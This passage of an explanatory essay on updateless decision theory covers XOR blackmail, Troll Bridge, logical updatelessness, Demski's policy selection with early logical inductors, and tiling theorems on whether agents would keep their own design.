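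Choosing a policy also fixes a standard failure of evidential decision theory (EDT). Soares and Fallenstein call the problem evidential blackmail, and later writers call it XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exactly one of these is true". An agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly, sends it a letter asking for $100 million. The researcher explains in the letter that he sends it only if either there is a scandal or the agent would pay on receiving it, but not both.

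An EDT agent that has received the letter reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and that if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. Before any letter arrives, the two policies look very different:

- A payer gets the letter whenever there is no scandal. It expects to lose 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million.
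- A refuser gets the letter only when there is a scandal. It expects to lose 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million.

Evidential UDT refuses to pay if its prior treats its policy and the scandal as independent. Counterfactual UDT also refuses, because the scandal does not depend on the algorithm's output. The EDT agent paid to avoid bad news, and evidential UDT avoids this mistake because it chooses its policy before the news arrives.

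### No observation at the bridge

The agent in Troll Bridge also avoids an action because of what the action would reveal. But it observes nothing before it chooses, so a policy is just an action, and UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 are equivalent there. The agent's reason not to cross comes from a theorem that crossing ends in an explosion. If its prior gives probability one to everything its logic proves, the prior already includes this theorem, so the agent has no earlier state of knowledge from which to choose without it.

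Evidential UDT therefore takes the stream, like the probabilistic agent examined earlier.

Counterfactual UDT crosses if the agent is confident that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent and holds this fact fixed when it supposes a different output. As with functional decision theory, the formula does not specify what to hold fixed. In counterfactual mugging, the agent has to hold the coin fixed and let Omega's prediction vary. At the bridge, it has to hold PA's consistency fixed even though PA proves that if the agent crosses, PA is inconsistent.

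The second troll, which destroys the bridge if the agent crosses after giving crossing probability zero, raises a further difficulty. Suppose the agent has no chicken rule and treats its own earlier probabilities as fixed. If it was certain that it would cross, crossing looks safe, so it crosses. If it was certain that it would take the stream, crossing looks fatal, so it takes the stream. Counterfactual UDT therefore permits a safe crossing here but does not guarantee one, even after someone has decided what to hold fixed.

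### Ignoring what one could prove

An evidential agent might still cross if it could choose its policy as though it had not yet found the harmful proof. This approach, called logical updatelessness, extends updatelessness from observations to mathematical facts. There are also reasons to want it besides Troll Bridge.

Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a digit of π, which counts as heads if it is even. An agent that can calculate the digit may prove that it is even before Omega asks for the money. Paying then looks like a certain loss, so an agent that respects logic refuses. Yet before the agent did the calculation, the bet was as good as one on an ordinary coin.

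*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives a related example, in which an agent learns a bit, 0 or 1, that a much more powerful predictor doesn't yet know. The agent takes $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, provided that the predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. If the reward is $100, an agent that takes the $5 only when the bit is 0 expects 0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × $110 = $57.50, while one that always takes the $10 gets just $10.

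A logical inductor that conditions on its actions ends up nearly always taking the $10, because there is no reward to win when the bit is 0, and the agent can no longer affect what it would have done otherwise when the bit is 1. Garrabrant compares the situation to keeping a secret. Someone who always declines to answer a certain kind of question is slightly worse off socially when she has nothing to hide, but her silence reveals nothing when she does.

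A Bayesian agent could solve the problem by going back to its prior. But an inductor's early prices are not a prior in this sense, because they can be almost anything before the market has had time to correct them.

### Stopping the market early

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski proposed using an early stage of the market anyway. For the nth decision, the agent first runs its inductor for only f(n) steps, where f(n) is much smaller than n. It uses those early prices to choose a policy, here a program that takes the later prices as input and returns an action. The agent then runs the inductor for all n steps and applies the policy. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent chooses its policy for the millionth decision after about 20 steps, and for the billionth after about 30.

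The early market can't even price statements that mention the number n, because writing n down takes too much space. It considers an unspecified decision x instead. With m = f(n), the agent chooses the policy p with the highest value of

E_m[U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p].

This is the market's expected utility for policy p in a decision whose policy the agent chooses at stage m. The agent also occasionally tries a random policy, and it adds new policies to its list slowly enough for the market to learn how much utility each one yields.

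The formula is evidential, since it conditions on the policy. Demski argued that stepping back to an early stage can provide much of what people want from counterfactuals. Someone outside a decision problem can put different agents into it and compare the results, but an agent inside the problem sees only its own situation. An early market has too little information to settle which policy will be chosen. He thought at the time that proposals for new kinds of counterfactual let their designers claim whatever results they wanted. He saw no single correct stage to return to, but thought some stages had most of the properties he expected of counterfactuals.

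The method does well when the agent has more computing power than its predictor. Suppose a predictor runs the same inductor for g(n) steps, fewer than n, and fills Newcomb's opaque box if it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take only that box. The agent has time to repeat the predictor's whole calculation, and once the agent knows what is in the box, taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. But if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor can work out which policy the agent chose and respond to it, so the early market favours a policy of taking one box.

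The same reasoning applies to a digit of π that the market can't calculate within f(n) steps. A slower-growing f lets the agent pay Omega for easier digits, but leaves the choice of policy to a market that has learned less about everything else. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the start and decide then how to respond. Demski replied that the initial beliefs would be too poor to recognise one.

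### Why stopping early doesn't save the traveller

Demski was fairly sure that policy selection fails on Troll Bridge. If f keeps growing, the early market will eventually have the Löbian proof, and from then on the agent will choose policies that avoid the bridge. If f stops growing, the agent might never see the proof, but it will choose every later policy with the same immature beliefs.

A growing f might still be useful if it kept the agent crossing the bridge for a very long time, but the harmful proof is short. Calculating a distant digit of π takes a great deal of work, so the market's prices can reflect Omega's rules long before they reflect the digit, and f(n) can fall anywhere in that interval. At the bridge, the prices have to reflect the troll's rule and how the agent chooses before they can show that deliberate crossings are safe. The Löbian proof starts from the same facts and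 needs only a few more steps, so there may be hardly any interval for f(n) to fall in.

This objection assumes that the proof moves the inductor's prices, which the market with a rich trader betting on safe crossings puts in doubt.

Richard Ngo suggested adding another level, in which an even earlier market, run for f(f(n)) steps, decides how to use the market at f(n). Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on logically updateless decisions, replied that extra levels protect better against harmful knowledge but also lead to more silly decisions by the earliest market. He argued that this trade-off has no general solution. Updating on too little leaves the market too chaotic, while updating on too much gives the agent harmful knowledge, and to avoid both, the agent would already need to know which information it wanted.

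By 2019, being updateless about mathematical facts no longer seemed to make sense to Demski, though he still thought it worthwhile to be updateless about observations. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (Demski, 2019) says that an agent's early beliefs would need at least to reflect how poor they are, and that logical induction gives essentially no such guarantee. He was uncomfortable with treating observations and mathematical facts so differently, because he didn't expect a clean division between them.

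The post's main example is a meeting of two updateless agents. Each wants to commit first so that the other has to adapt, and therefore tries to decide before learning much about the other. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision" and suggests that agents might instead learn from experience when to behave updatelessly.

### The versions on five problems

In the table below, "proved" means the result follows from the stated assumptions by proof or direct calculation. "Argued" means it rests on an informal step, such as a judgement about what depends on what. Evidential UDT here assigns probability one to every theorem and a positive probability to each of its options.

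| | Evidential UDT | Counterfactual UDT | Policy selection with an early inductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-and-ten | Takes $10 (proved) | Takes $10 (argued) | Learns to take $10 (argued) |
| Troll Bridge | Takes the stream (proved) | Crosses if PA's consistency stays fixed (argued) | Eventually takes the stream (argued; sketch unchecked) |
| Newcomb's problem | Takes one box if its choice is good evidence of the prediction (proved) | Takes one box if the prediction depends on its output (argued) | Takes one box if f(n) is small enough compared with the predictor's running time (argued) |
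| XOR blackmail | Refuses to pay if its prior treats policy and scandal as independent (proved) | Refuses to pay (argued) | Refuses to pay (argued) |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pays (proved) | Pays (argued) | Pays if the coin is too hard to calculate in f(n) steps (argued) |

Evidential and counterfactual UDT disagree only on Troll Bridge. The counterfactual column contains no proofs because its entries depend on judgements about what to hold fixed.

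### Agents that would keep their own design

We can also compare decision theories by asking whether an agent that follows one would want to replace it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. They study the evidential forms of UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 and present their proofs as preliminary sketches.

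The result for UDT 1.1 depends on one assumption, called policy fairness. Suppose a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron so that it will later turn left. It could instead pretend to solder and then turn left anyway. Under policy fairness, the robot expects the same utility from both policies because they look the same from outside. Every policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good alternative that doesn't, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

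Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 settles every action in one calculation and never has to trust a later decision. A realistic agent does some of its thinking when a situation arises, so it should be able to trust its later self without predicting exactly what that self will do. UDT 1.0 is closer to such an agent. Their first theorem about UDT 1.0 assumes that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions is also at least as good when taken singly. This assumption rules out problems like the two buttons, but it comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good.

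Another theorem about UDT 1.0 replaces that assumption with more specific ones. Suppose that self-modifying now would force the agent to take action b in some other situation.

1. The modification is worth the same as pretending to modify itself while already having a policy of taking b. This is a finer version of the fairness assumption.
2. That is worth no more than the best possible combination of an ordinary action now and some action in the other situation.
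3. The agent expects to do at least as well if, in the other situation, it takes whatever action belongs to the best combination, even if it doesn't know which action that is.
4. The agent is certain that this is also the action UDT 1.0 would choose there.
5. The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, so it already expects to take that action. The modification is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action now.

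The theorem also requires that each self-modification change only one response and not force further modifications. Demski and colleagues consider step 3 too strong. The agent must know or overestimate how good its later action will be, though it need not know what that action is. This is like knowing the value of one's next chess move before finding it.

These theorems don't settle which version of UDT is right. The argument for UDT 1.1 uses only fairness and the fact that the agent picks the best policy, so it also works with E[U | do(D = π)], provided that fairness holds for those expectations too. The argument for UDT 1.0 relies on conditioning at step 5. If the agent is already certain of something, conditioning on it changes nothing, but a theory of counterfactuals would need an axiom to guarantee the same.

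Policy fairness does not favour crossing the bridge. Suppose an evidential agent is certain of an explosion if it crosses, but could rewrite itself as a program that crosses. Policy fairness requires it to expect an explosion if it crosses after the rewrite too, so it stays in the stream and sees no reason to rewrite itself. The agent is stable, but that is no evidence that its reasoning about the bridge is sound. The probabilistic troll also conflicts with the idea behind fairness, since Demski and colleagues consider it unfair to punish an agent for the details of how it thinks.

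### Treating thought as observation

The last part of *Understanding Trust* returns to logical updatelessness, with a mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and every bias is equally likely. Omega first shows the agent ten practice flips. If all ten land heads, the probability that the next flip lands heads is 11/12.

If Omega asks only what the agent would do after seeing these ten flips, paying has an expected value of (1/12) × $100 − (11/12) × $10, a loss of about 83 cents, so UDT 1.1 refuses. If Omega instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, UDT 1.1 pays whatever the practice flips show. The agent should use its evidence to the extent that Omega does. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, and so act as if it had updated unless it has a good reason not to. This would limit the damage from poor early beliefs.

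To do this, the agent needs to know what counts as an observation when it only thinks. One option is the market's whole list of prices, but a statement recording it is longer than any statement the market currently prices. In unpublished work, Eisenstat proposed assigning probabilities to these long statements so that today's price for a claim is the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by how likely each price list is. A change in prices would then be an ordinary update on learning the new list. These constraints are incomplete, because a market could satisfy them by assigning probability 1 to its prices never changing.

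If the construction worked, finding the Löbian proof would be an observation, and "cross even if this proof appears" would be a policy. An evidential agent could choose that policy if, before the proof appeared, it expected the policy to succeed. The proposal doesn't ensure that the agent would expect this, and Demski and colleagues do not discuss Troll Bridge. They conjecture that a few more constraints would let UDT 1.0 work with a logical inductor. An earlier attempt by Soto and Demski produced no tiling theorem and a version of UDT that they did not consider very good.

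A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to remove the strong assumption at step 3. An agent that must reach the global optimum then has to explore its environment, which would be awkward at a bridge whose troll punishes exploration. Demski's recent work has moved to the simpler case of agents that update on what they learn. *Abram Demski*, a page from the research mentoring programme MATS, describes a project on when one logical inductor should trust another, with one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other the progress of AI.
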